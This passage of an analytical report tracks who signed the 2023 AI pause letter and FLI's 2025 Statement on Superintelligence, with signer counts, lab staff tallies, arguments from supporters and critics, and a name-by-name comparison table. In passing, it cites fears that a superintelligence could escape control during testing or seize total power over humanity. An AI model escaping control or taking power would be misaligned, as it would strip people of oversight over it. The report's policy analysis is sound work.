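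At least ten of the 33 had already signed the extinction statement, including Gao, Zaremba, Hubinger and Goodfellow. The three DeepMind researchers listed near the top of the pause letter, Krakovna, Kenton and Ramana Kumar, signed both later texts, though Kumar had left the company by 2025. Some people inside the labs will apparently sign almost any serious warning about AI, and a larger group will sign only if the text does not restrict training. A few lab employees later signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which asked for a prohibition.

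### Safety groups that wanted more

Some safety groups called for halts to advanced AI development between the two texts. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, calls for an international pause on training the most powerful systems. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said it wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in the same month as the red lines call. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years.

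PauseAI signed the red lines call as an organization. MIRI and ControlAI did not, but their chief executives, Malo Bourgon and Miotti, signed as individuals, as did Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behavior, also signed. People who wanted a halt also thought the limits worth having, so signing the call doesn't mean that someone preferred limits to a halt.

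Most of these groups were not new to this view. Soares and Miotti both appear in the copy of the pause letter's list, and Yudkowsky had publicly argued in 2023 for the goal that MIRI adopted in 2024.

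## October 2025: researchers and organizations behind the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the 2025 statement on Wednesday 22 October, a month after the red lines call. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers at launch. FLI had presumably approached most of them beforehand, as it had with the pause letter. The public then joined in, and on the same day The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatures and FLI announced over 15,000.

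Within days, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the count at 32,214 signatures in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* (2025). The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000 in a newsletter that seems to date from around 31 October, judging by the deadlines it mentions.

If the newsletter's count is comparable to the 71,390 on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) website for the statement, about nine in ten of those people signed in the first ten days, while the Associated Press, CNBC, the Guardian and others were covering the story. FLI also gives a total of 134,015 without explaining it. That total would imply a second wave of signatures, which nobody reported.

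Someone who shared the Future of Life Institute's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Ekō's parallel petition checked signers less strictly. Safety researchers must have been a small share of the people who signed the statement or the petition. They are easier to find among the names published at launch and through their own public comments.

### The wider coalition and the poll

FLI recruited well beyond science. The signers included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, FLI hoped they would appeal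 to Donald Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. The religious signers included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Among the celebrities were Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the musician will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety concluded from this breadth that "opinions are changing on the matter". That may be true, but most of these people had no well-known view on halting AI in 2023, so their signatures aren't evidence that they changed their minds.

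The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also polled 2,000 US adults and published the results with the statement. In FLI's fuller wording, 64% said "superhuman AI" should not be developed until someone proves it safe and controllable, "or should never be developed". The 64% therefore includes both people who want a conditional delay and people who want a permanent ban, but in the launch release Hardin presents them as supporters of a conditional delay.

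Both groups would probably accept a prohibition today, so 64% is a fair estimate of support for one, give or take about two points if the sample was random. But it overstates support for the statement's terms, which allow the prohibition to end. In the same poll, 73% favored robust regulation and 12% opposed strong regulation. At least 9% of respondents therefore wanted robust regulation but chose neither form of prohibition.

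FLI also used the poll to argue that superintelligence "sorely lacks" the public buy-in that the statement requires.

### Researchers and heads of safety groups

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both helped with the pause letter, were listed near the top of the statement's front page, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who had not been on the early copy of the 2023 list. Two prominent computer scientists in China also signed. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua.

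Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre run FLI and launched the statement, so their signatures don't show how widely support spread. Signatures from people who run other safety groups are better evidence of that, though some are better documented than others.

| Signer | Affiliation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Hardin |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Hardin |
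| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Asia Business Daily |
| Zhang Yaqin | Tsinghua University | Asia Business Daily |
| Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Mowshowitz, among comments by signers |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior | Mowshowitz, among comments by signers |
| Tristan Harris | Center for Humane Technology | His own announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz |
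| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | One forum comment |

The evidence for Elmore is the weakest. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that PauseAI clearly opposed the race to superintelligence and that "Holly signed the superintelligence petition". Given the context, the commenter almost certainly meant Elmore, and it would be surprising if the head of a group that campaigns for a pause had refused to sign.

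Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Mowshowitz also said they had signed. In its newsletter, FLI mentions signers who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

When the policy writer Dean Ball attacked the statement online, the blogger Scott Alexander defended it, as did someone Mowshowitz calls Simeon, probably Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI. Mowshowitz describes their arguments but doesn't say that either man signed it.

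### Why they signed

Bengio's reasons closely followed the statement's two conditions. He expected frontier systems to surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". Before anyone went further, he wanted scientists to work out how to design AI that could not harm people, whether through misalignment or malicious use. He also wanted the public to have more say. He presented these as ways to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he was not ruling it out forever.

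Ladish thought it would be "insane" for companies to develop superintelligence under intense competition and with anything like today's understanding. He said the definition of superintelligence mattered to him because a system that beats everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks would be better than humans at persuasion, hacking, research and politics, as well as at mathematics and coding.

Harris argued that neither Washington nor Beijing "wins" by building something much smarter than themselves that they can't control. As evidence that the two governments could cooperate, he cited the agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which he said Xi had personally asked to discuss. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because keeping AI away from launch decisions doesn't require either country to give up an economic advantage,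 whereas forgoing superintelligence might require both to give up a large one. The signatures of Yao and Zhang help Harris's case a little, since they suggest that senior Chinese scientists share the concern, but neither man can commit the Chinese government to anything.

Tegmark had a further purpose, which he explained in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), a post on LessWrong. He thought people worried about AI had increasingly split into two camps:

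- **Camp A** thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so its own company or country had better build it first and do so safely.
- **Camp B** thinks nobody should race to build it, because the result could be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny or extinction.

Both camps had signed the extinction statement, so a signature did not show which camp someone belonged to. Tegmark said that making the public and policymakers aware of the difference between the camps was "a key goal" of the 2025 statement.

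This is a version of the stable factions hypothesis, with the added claim that the split has been growing. Tegmark offered no counts and relied on his own experience. The pause letter had already divided people in much the same way, since Bengio signed it and Sam Altman didn't, so a similar division in 2025 doesn't show that the camps had moved further apart. One commenter described switching camps. They had once wanted to build superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but gave up that view when they realized how hard it was to align. They still expected Camp B to fail, but said they took part in its efforts to the extent that it had any chance.

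Other commenters disliked dividing people into camps. One worried that naming the camps would harden them. Another proposed a third group of people who are unsure whether anyone can stop the race, or make superintelligence safe if it continues, and who want both efforts funded. A critic replied that almost nobody who claims that position really acts on it. If the third group exists, signatures will be a poor guide to who belongs to it, since some members could sign in good faith and others could decline for reasons that have little to do with opposing a halt.

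FLI deliberately left the statement's terms undefined. Tegmark argued that experts and legislators should settle the wording of laws once there is political will for a ban. He compared this to laws against child pornography, where broad agreement on a ban came before detailed definitions. Leaving the terms undefined is a reasonable way to build a coalition, but it makes signatures harder to interpret.

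### Ban, pause or safety requirement

Signers disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. A scientist who signed it described it in Asia Times as a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause that FLI had asked for in 2023. Russell denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. He called it a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" for a technology whose developers think it has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

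The two descriptions are closer than they look. If the law requires a developer to show that a system is safe, and nobody knows how to show that, the requirement acts as a ban until someone works out how. Russell was describing the prohibition's purpose, and the other scientist was describing its initial effect. Tegmark made the connection explicit by comparing Camp B's preferred rules to the US Food and Drug Administration's, which he called a strict ban on releasing medicines that have not passed clinical trials.

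The comparison with medicines is inexact, though, because FLI's conditions would apply before development. A drug company may develop a new medicine, test it on volunteers under supervision and then apply to sell it, whereas AI developers would have to satisfy scientists about a system that does not exist yet. One argument for the difference is that a superintelligence could escape control during testing. But FLI's conditions are still stricter than the rules on medicines, so "ban" is the more accurate word on this point.

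In the LessWrong discussion, one supporter of the statement suggested that it need not lead to a law. The commenter noted that scientists agreed to a moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments in 1975 without any legislation, and that space agencies adopted guidelines against contaminating other planets. In the commenter's view, consensus and moral pressure were enough in those cases but might not be for AI. There is good reason to doubt that they would be, because companies have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on building more capable models, and the biologists of 1975 had nothing comparable at stake.

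### Signers who wanted more

Soares would have written a different statement, but he signed this one to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", as Mowshowitz summarized it. He wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, so the statement was much milder than his own position. It was probably milder than Elmore's too, given PauseAI's call for an international pause.

Another signer, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, thought the prohibition should also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. They argued that nobody can tell in advance that a development will lead to AGI but not to superintelligence. They gave the example of an uploaded human mind that never needs to sleep, which its owners could make superintelligent just by running it faster on more hardware or creating many copies.

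If that is right, a prohibition that starts at superintelligence starts too late, because the last step could be as simple as buying more computers. The thought experiment doesn't quite prove this, because FLI's definition requires a system to outperform all humans. A thousand fast copies of an average person could do an enormous amount of work but might still fail to find a proof that the best living mathematician could find. The argument is stronger if the first AGI can match the best experts in every field, because then speed and numbers would probably be enough.

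Someone replied that they also wanted an AGI prohibition, but that this was not the statement's purpose. They thought there was probably enough agreement to say that building superintelligence under current conditions would be bad, but not enough to say that AGI development must therefore stop. This practical reason for leaving AGI out implies that some signatories would have signed a stricter text.

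Supporters also disagreed over how long the prohibition should last. Fry said in the launch release that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that humans could neither understand nor control. On that view, scientists could never reach the consensus that FLI requires, and the prohibition would be permanent. Bengio thought the problem might have a scientific solution. Commenters under Tegmark's post argued about whether this difference matters now. One said that "never" and "not until it's safe" lead to the same recommendations for the foreseeable future, and cited the campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI as allies who differ on the question. Another thought people who say "not until it's safe" might refuse to support measures that would greatly reduce the chance of superintelligence ever being built. The disagreement seems to have had little practical effect so far, but it would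 matter if researchers began to claim that they could build superintelligence safely.

### Organizations and funders

FLI invited both organizations and individuals to take part. Its campaign toolkit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, includes a social media template to which anyone "signing on behalf of an organization" can add a logo. Soares, Ladish and Harris, however, signed as individuals.

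Neither ControlAI nor its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, is publicly known to have signed in October 2025. This is the most surprising absence, since Miotti wants a ban on superintelligence and a commenter on Tegmark's post placed the group "firmly in Camp B". In March 2026, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), another statement backed by FLI, alongside unions such as the American Federation of Teachers. ControlAI seems unlikely to have objected to the 2025 statement, so its absence more likely reflects an incomplete record than disagreement.

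It is unclear whether the Center for AI Safety or its director, Dan Hendrycks, signed the statement. The center's newsletter praised FLI's coalition as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and called the statement a "moratorium", the label Russell had rejected, but it did not say that either had signed. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, is not known to have signed.

FLI's launch release, its newsletter and AFP's report do not mention METR or Apollo Research. This is almost no evidence that their staff didn't sign, because the writers were choosing famous names and had little reason to mention a small testing organization. Staff of both groups had signed the red lines call, another public demand, a month earlier, but it is unknown whether any of them also signed the 2025 statement.

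The large funders are also missing from that coverage. Someone who reposted Tegmark's essay *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of the effective altruism movement was in Camp A. The movement includes some of the main donors to AI safety work, and the poster later suggested that investments in Anthropic had influenced these donors. Another user replied with a poll of forum users. Of 39 votes, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred, and only 5% wanted to speed up development in a safe US lab.

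The original poster answered that no large donors had voted, and neither had anyone representing Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. This is a fair objection to the poll, which was also tiny, but the claim about the donors had no better support. Nobody in the exchange named a funder who had refused a request to sign.

Two smaller funders, the investor Albert Wenger and his wife Gigi, did explain why they signed. They support research on AI safety, including work on teaching models good values from the start of training. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, an undated post on Wenger's blog, Continuations, they say they had previously declined to support appeals for a pause because they hoped the leading labs would make more progress on alignment and society would prepare better for advanced AI. Over the month before they signed, they came to believe that AI capabilities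 had moved far beyond what anyone was prepared for. They now want to "buy time" before AI systems begin improving themselves in earnest.

Their account is good evidence that they changed their position, because they say what they used to think and what changed their minds. The new wording cannot fully explain the change, since they also promised to propose how a pause might work and to argue that it could even be in the labs' economic interest.

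## October 2025: lab staff who signed and the arguments of those who refused

By early November 2025, 15 employees of the three leading labs had signed the 2025 statement, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Six worked at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, and none belonged to their company's leadership. FLI found no signers at Meta, at Elon Musk's company xAI, or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only company head FLI counted as a signer.

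### The count and its gaps

The figures come from an undated table by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It covers the same eight companies as FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety. FLI published that edition in December 2025 but stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, so the count probably covers the first two and a half weeks after the statement's release.

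FLI doesn't explain how it made the count or name the people in it, so readers can't tell whether the five at Google DeepMind include Victoria Krakovna, an FLI co-founder. If FLI's staff searched the public list for stated employers, they would have missed anyone who signed without giving one. The zero for Meta conflicts with FLI's late October newsletter, which mentioned signers who worked there. Those signers may have left Meta within days, or FLI may have counted only some kinds of staff.

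The Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats the same three numbers in the same words and adds a zero for the French company Mistral. FLI collected evidence for that edition until 3 June 2026. Elsewhere in the document, FLI labels new material as an update and older material as a recap, but the entries on the statement have neither label. All three totals could have stayed the same through seven months of hiring and resignations, but it seems more likely that nobody recounted.

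| Employer | Pause letter (March 2023) | Red lines call (September 2025) | 2025 statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 18 | 5 |

Fewer than half as many lab employees signed the 2025 statement as signed the red lines call a month earlier. Their beliefs about AI can't have changed much in a month, so the difference is probably due to the texts or to how the organizers recruited. As ordinarily read, the 2025 statement would not have stopped any current training run, but its use of the word "prohibition" may have put people off, as may the tone of FLI's campaign. One signer, commenting on Max Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, thought the line "Let's take our future back from Big Tech" in an announcement email they had received might alienate undecided people at large technology companies.

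The number of known signers at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero in 2023 to ten in 2025, but without names nobody can tell how many of the ten had changed their minds.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) should value Zhang's signature most, since its index says endorsement matters especially when it comes from a company's leaders. But in a December 2025 press release, FLI described all the companies in the index, including Z.ai, as "explicitly racing to develop AGI/superintelligence". The following summer, its reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety and called the company's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". Signing did not require Zhang to change anything Z.ai was doing, and there is no evidence that he did.

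### The heads of the American labs

Tegmark wrote that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier labs to sign and that none did. Their absence is better evidence of refusal than most, since by his account they were asked. But Tegmark is the only source for the invitations, and he did not name the people he invited or report any reasons they gave.

When the statement came out, Harrison Dupré noted in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that the signatories did not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, or David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar. She found Altman's absence striking because he had signed earlier warnings about AI. Demis Hassabis didn't sign either, according to FLI's count, though Tegmark may not have counted him as the head of a US lab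 because he runs Google DeepMind from London.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis publicly acknowledged that the danger was serious by signing the extinction statement, but they did not sign FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Musk is the best-known person who signed the 2023 pause letter but not the 2025 statement. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected him little in March 2023, when his AI company was a few weeks old, but by 2025 xAI was training large models. He still seems to fear AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, he told jurors in his 2026 court case against Altman that AI "could kill us all".

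Other industry figures didn't sign because they didn't believe the statement's premise. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and thinks some large companies use them to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had recently called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it. LeCun thought large language models were a dead end, so he had little reason to want a prohibition on what they might become, and he had opposed limits on AI research since 2023.

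### Fear of signing

A man at one of the top companies told Tegmark he would have signed if he hadn't been afraid of the professional consequences. Tegmark invited employees with the same worry to email him saying "I'll sign this if N others from my company do", with N set at 5, 10 or any number that made them comfortable.

Suppose existing signers count toward N. At OpenAI, which had four signers, an employee who chose 5 would be one short, but if two employees chose 5, each would count toward the other's total and both could sign. At Anthropic, which had six signers, an employee who chose 5 could sign immediately. At Meta, which had none, six people would have to choose 5 before any of them signed. The offer is most useful at companies where nobody has signed yet, but it also needs the most volunteers there.

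The offer protects people from standing out, but not from an employer who would resent the whole group. Anyone who accepts it must also tell the head of an outside campaign in writing that they disagree with their employer. Tegmark has not reported how many people wrote to him. Each of the three labs had no more than six signers by November, so no group that had set N at 10 could have signed by then.

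One commenter under Tegmark's post thought the fear that signing would harm someone's career was misplaced, at least at OpenAI. The commenter evidently worked there, because they invited colleagues to discuss the matter on the company's Slack. They disagreed with the statement and would not sign it, but encouraged any OpenAI employee who wanted to sign to do so. They said colleagues had signed a petition for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and as far as they knew, none had met any pushback.

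This is a fairly good precedent, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and those employees publicly contradicted their employer. But the account is secondhand, and the bill would have added testing and reporting duties without prohibiting what OpenAI was trying to build. Someone replied that they didn't expect the reassurance to produce more signatures, because people at the lab were probably worried about the future climate as well as the current one.

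Another commenter, who supported the statement, said that lab employees don't know how many of their colleagues think the goal is wrong, and that a company that needs investment has no incentive to let them find out. The commenter thought this was why most of the people who have spoken out had already left the labs. If that is right, the count of 15 understates support for the statement among lab staff, though nobody knows by how much.

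### Undefined terms and secret projects

The OpenAI employee had two objections to the statement itself. They wrote that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, and even less agreement on what it means to work on superintelligence as opposed to AI in general. They also expected that a prohibition would push companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which they considered terrible for safety because they thought transparency was the key to a good outcome.

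The Future of Life Institute's description of superintelligence conveys what the signers fear, but a court could not apply it without knowing which tasks count, how large a margin is significant and who does the measuring. Tegmark replied that legislators and experts should work this out once there is political will for a ban. Zvi Mowshowitz suggested a rule that doesn't depend on testing a finished system, reading the statement as opposing any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. Applying that rule would require estimating the chance, and people in the field disagree greatly about it.

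The commenter who had blamed the lack of information inside the labs told the OpenAI employee that the employee had misread the statement as a call for international law, when shared norms might be enough. This reply is weak because "prohibition" is a legal word, and the employee's reading was close to that of Tegmark, the statement's main promoter, who was talking about legislators.

The objection about secrecy depends on what a prohibition would include. Unlike the pause letter, the 2025 statement does not call for verification, so a government could satisfy it with a law but no compliance checks, which would reward concealment. A law with inspections might leave outsiders better informed than they are now. Companies already use models internally before releasing them, and FLI's 2026 index urges OpenAI to assess the risks before internal use rather than afterward.

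### Public buy-in

A commenter who had signed "the 2023 statement", presumably the extinction statement, refused to sign the 2025 one because it also required public buy-in. They would happily have signed if its only condition had been scientific consensus on safety. Decades of living in California, where voters decide many questions by ballot, had made them skeptical of direct democracy, and, citing Brexit, they did not want polls or a vote to settle a critical decision.

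Someone replied that the condition requires only some way for humanity at large to have a say. They argued that the world should not build superintelligence if it might doom everyone, and that even if it were safe, people might have good reasons for not wanting it. The first commenter accepted that the wording doesn't demand a referendum but thought polls or votes were the most likely way to find out what people want. They then listed things that many people had opposed and that turned out well, including the smallpox vaccine, seat belts, unleaded gasoline and microwave ovens. They wrote that the world would be "massively worse off" if societies had adopted only what people wanted over the past few centuries.

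The commenter was right to expect polls, since FLI had used one to argue that superintelligence lacked public support. Their examples are less convincing, because people could refuse a microwave oven and a country could repeal seat-belt laws, but nobody could opt out of superintelligence, and its opponents doubt that anyone could reverse it. The examples do show that waiting for public approval can delay something valuable. How much that matters depends on how valuable a safe superintelligence would be.

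Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed, said that while he worked at OpenAI he heard people say the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because the public might otherwise get angry and stop it. This should worry supporters of the condition more, because a developer with a large marketing budget could try to produce the buy-in that FLI requires. FLI also requires scientific consensus, and researchers are harder to win over by advertising, though many of them work for the developers.

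The commenter from California agreed that nobody should build superintelligence before scientists think it is safe, which already amounts to supporting a halt. They did not sign because of the statement's condition about public support.

### Stopping alone

Another commenter on Tegmark's post was annoyed that he and others misunderstood their position. They wanted people to try for strong global coordination, and also to invest in safety in case it failed. They wrote that "a relatively responsible developer shouldn't unilaterally stop". The usual reasoning is that a careful company that stops loses its best researchers and its influence over the rules, and that superintelligence still arrives at about the same time, built by rivals who take fewer precautions.

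This is an argument against one company stopping alone, but FLI called for a prohibition covering all companies, so someone could accept the argument and still sign. To refuse because of it, they would also have to think that a general prohibition is unattainable or that campaigning for one does harm, perhaps because governments would restrain only the companies willing to obey.

Any company that considers itself responsible can also make this argument. FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety in 2026, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. FLI is a party to this dispute, and one of the reviewers, Stuart Russell, signed the statement. Still, if the grades are roughly right, even the highest-graded companies are not responsible enough, though they are more responsible than their rivals.

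FLI also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold, some citing competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they want the option of a pause, but only if other well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. If each company waits for the others, none will stop, and the usual remedy is a law that binds them all. The argument against stopping alone is therefore, if anything, a reason to want such a law.

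One commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether safety research at a lab is worth doing even though it might "provide cover for racing". If a company's reputation for caution attracts talent and investment that speed up the whole field, the company could do more harm than its precautions prevent. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence about the size of either effect.

### Enforcement and unchecked power

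Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, made the most influential public case against the statement. He argued that a prohibition leaves only bad options. Without global coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible, and a ban in one country will achieve little. Coordination strong enough to stop everyone would create an organization with almost unlimited power. Ball thought the statement was easy to sign only because it skipped this choice, and that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

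Scott Alexander replied that people may state a goal before they have a mechanism, and that once everyone can see how many others share the goal, they can start to propose specific plans. He also doubted that a prohibition had to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that reformers called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to enforce, and that he and Tegmark had different ideas of what superintelligence would be.

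Ball was right about enforcement, but that doesn't prove his two options are the only ones. Simeon, who also defended the statement against Ball, noted that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralizing power, and thought other arrangements would provide more safety with less centralization than Ball's version. How much power enforcement would need depends largely on what it takes to build superintelligence. If it takes data centers that cost billions of dollars, inspectors could watch a limited number of sites, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. A commenter under Tegmark's post recommended that agency as a better model than the US Food and Drug Administration. If a small team could do it with a clever algorithm and ordinary hardware, governments would need something close to the surveillance Ball feared. The statement's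 signers and critics can each disagree among themselves about which is true.

Some people also cited unchecked power as a reason to support a prohibition. One commenter expected the race to continue until the winner, or the AI it had built, had total power over humanity, and concluded that stopping the race was the only option, however difficult. Ball compared a world with strong enforcement to the present, while his opponents compared it to the world they expect after someone builds superintelligence.

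A commenter who leaned toward Tegmark's Camp A explained why people like them don't automatically sign such texts. They found calls for a multinational ban unconvincing while Russia was fighting a war in Europe and, in their view, China was preparing to invade an American ally. They would have taken a proposal more seriously if it had resembled New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, or the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program. They also rejected the idea that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, because they thought researchers could learn from systems just short of it.

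Their point about learning works better against Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand to end all large training runs, which they also criticized, than against FLI's text. A prohibition that begins at superintelligence leaves developers free to build and study weaker systems. But it requires someone to know where that threshold is, and a signer of the statement had already argued that nobody can.

Ball also objected to the conditions. He told his critics that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see how existing research could proceed under a requirement to show safety first. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI added the requirement as a concession to people like Ball. Simeon thought developers could prove a system safe before building it. Mowshowitz did not think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and wanted developers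 to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other technologies. That standard is easier to meet and answers part of Ball's worry, but FLI's wording, that it "will be done safely and controllably", is closer to Simeon's view.

Mowshowitz also doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban. Shapira's introduction supports this doubt. He told listeners that Ball "completely disagrees" with banning superintelligence, though that is the host's wording and not Ball's. Tegmark and Ball debated the statement on the podcast in November. The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* mention the risks of a ban by one country alone and list regulation and legal liability for harm as other options.

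In July 2026 Ball's name appeared among the signatures on a public statement by employees of AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), which copies the signatures, lists him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Pacing doesn't require a prohibition, so he could sign without contradicting anything he had said against FLI's statement.

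## The same people in 2023 and 2025, name by name

Dean Ball publicly opposed the 2025 statement, but his view of the pause letter in 2023 is unclear. Most people in this debate have a similar gap in their record for one year or the other, so we can't count how many changed their minds just by comparing the two lists. The alternative is to look up a panel of named people in both years and see how much the gaps matter.

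### The panel

The panel has 29 members. Thirteen are included because of their jobs, regardless of how they responded to the two texts. They are the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the heads of nine safety groups involved in the debate over halting AI. The other sixteen are researchers, writers and people at AI companies who signed or publicly objected to at least one of the texts. FLI's founders, including Max Tegmark and Victoria Krakovna, are excluded because their signatures supported their own organization's campaigns.

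In the table, "signed" means that a source lists the person as a signer, and "declined" means that the person refused to sign or publicly criticized the text. "Asked" is used for Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, the most likely recipients of the invitations Tegmark described in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*. No head of a US frontier lab accepted. "No record" means that the table's sources contain neither a signature nor a refusal.

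The only source for several of the 2023 signatures is *List of Signatories in the Letter*, the unofficial blog copy. The main sources for 2025 are the Future of Life Institute's launch release, one of its newsletters, and Zvi Mowshowitz's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, which quotes several signers.

| Person | Position | Pause letter (March 2023) | 2025 statement (October 2025) |
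|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Declined: his remarks in April 2023 | Asked: Tegmark's post |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | No record | Asked: Tegmark's post |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | No record | No record |
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX, then also xAI | Signed: Perrigo | Asked: Tegmark's post |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Signed: blog copy | Signed: Mowshowitz |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Security researcher, later Palisade Research | Signed: blog copy | Signed: Mowshowitz |
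| Tristan Harris | Center for Humane Technology | Signed: EMSNow | Signed: Mowshowitz |
| Connor Leahy | Conjecture | Signed: Fortune | No record |
| Andrea Miotti | Conjecture, later ControlAI | Signed: blog copy | No record |
| Siméon Campos | SaferAI | Signed: blog copy | No record |
| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | No record | Signed: comment under Tegmark's post |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | No record | No record |
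| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | No record | No record |
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | Signed: Mila | Signed: Hardin |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Signed: The Decoder | Signed: Hardin |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google until May 2023 | No record | Signed: Hardin |
| Gary Marcus | New York University | Signed: The Decoder | No record |
| David Krueger | Cambridge in 2023 | Signed: blog copy | No record |
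| Roman Yampolskiy | Academic | Signed: blog copy | No record |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | Declined: his TIME article | No record |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Writer | Declined: his own post | Signed: his own post |
| Yann LeCun | Meta | Declined: his own statement | No record |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford | Declined: his Twitter post | No record |
| Timnit Gebru | AI ethics researcher | Declined: joint statement | No record |
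| Dean Ball | Policy writer | No record | Declined: Mowshowitz |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI in 2023 | Signed: Fortune | Signed: FLI newsletter |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI in 2023 | No record | Signed: Mowshowitz |
| Zachary Kenton | Google DeepMind | Signed: EMSNow | No record |
| Ramana Kumar | DeepMind in 2023 | Signed: EMSNow | No record |

### Counting the records

Of the 58 entries, 23 are blank, eight for 2023 and 15 for 2025. The 2025 column has more blanks because a blogger copied almost all of the 2023 list, while the 2025 press release and news reports picked out famous names. Only nine people have both entries filled in.

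The second column of figures is a looser count that treats people missing from the blog copy as non-signers. The copy includes most of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec thanked by name, so an early signer had a good chance of appearing there. People missing from it probably didn't sign in March 2023, although they may have signed later.

| Record | Entries for both years | Counting absence from the 2023 copy as not signing |
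|---|---|---|
| Signed both | 6 | 6 |
| Only 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 3 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 15 |

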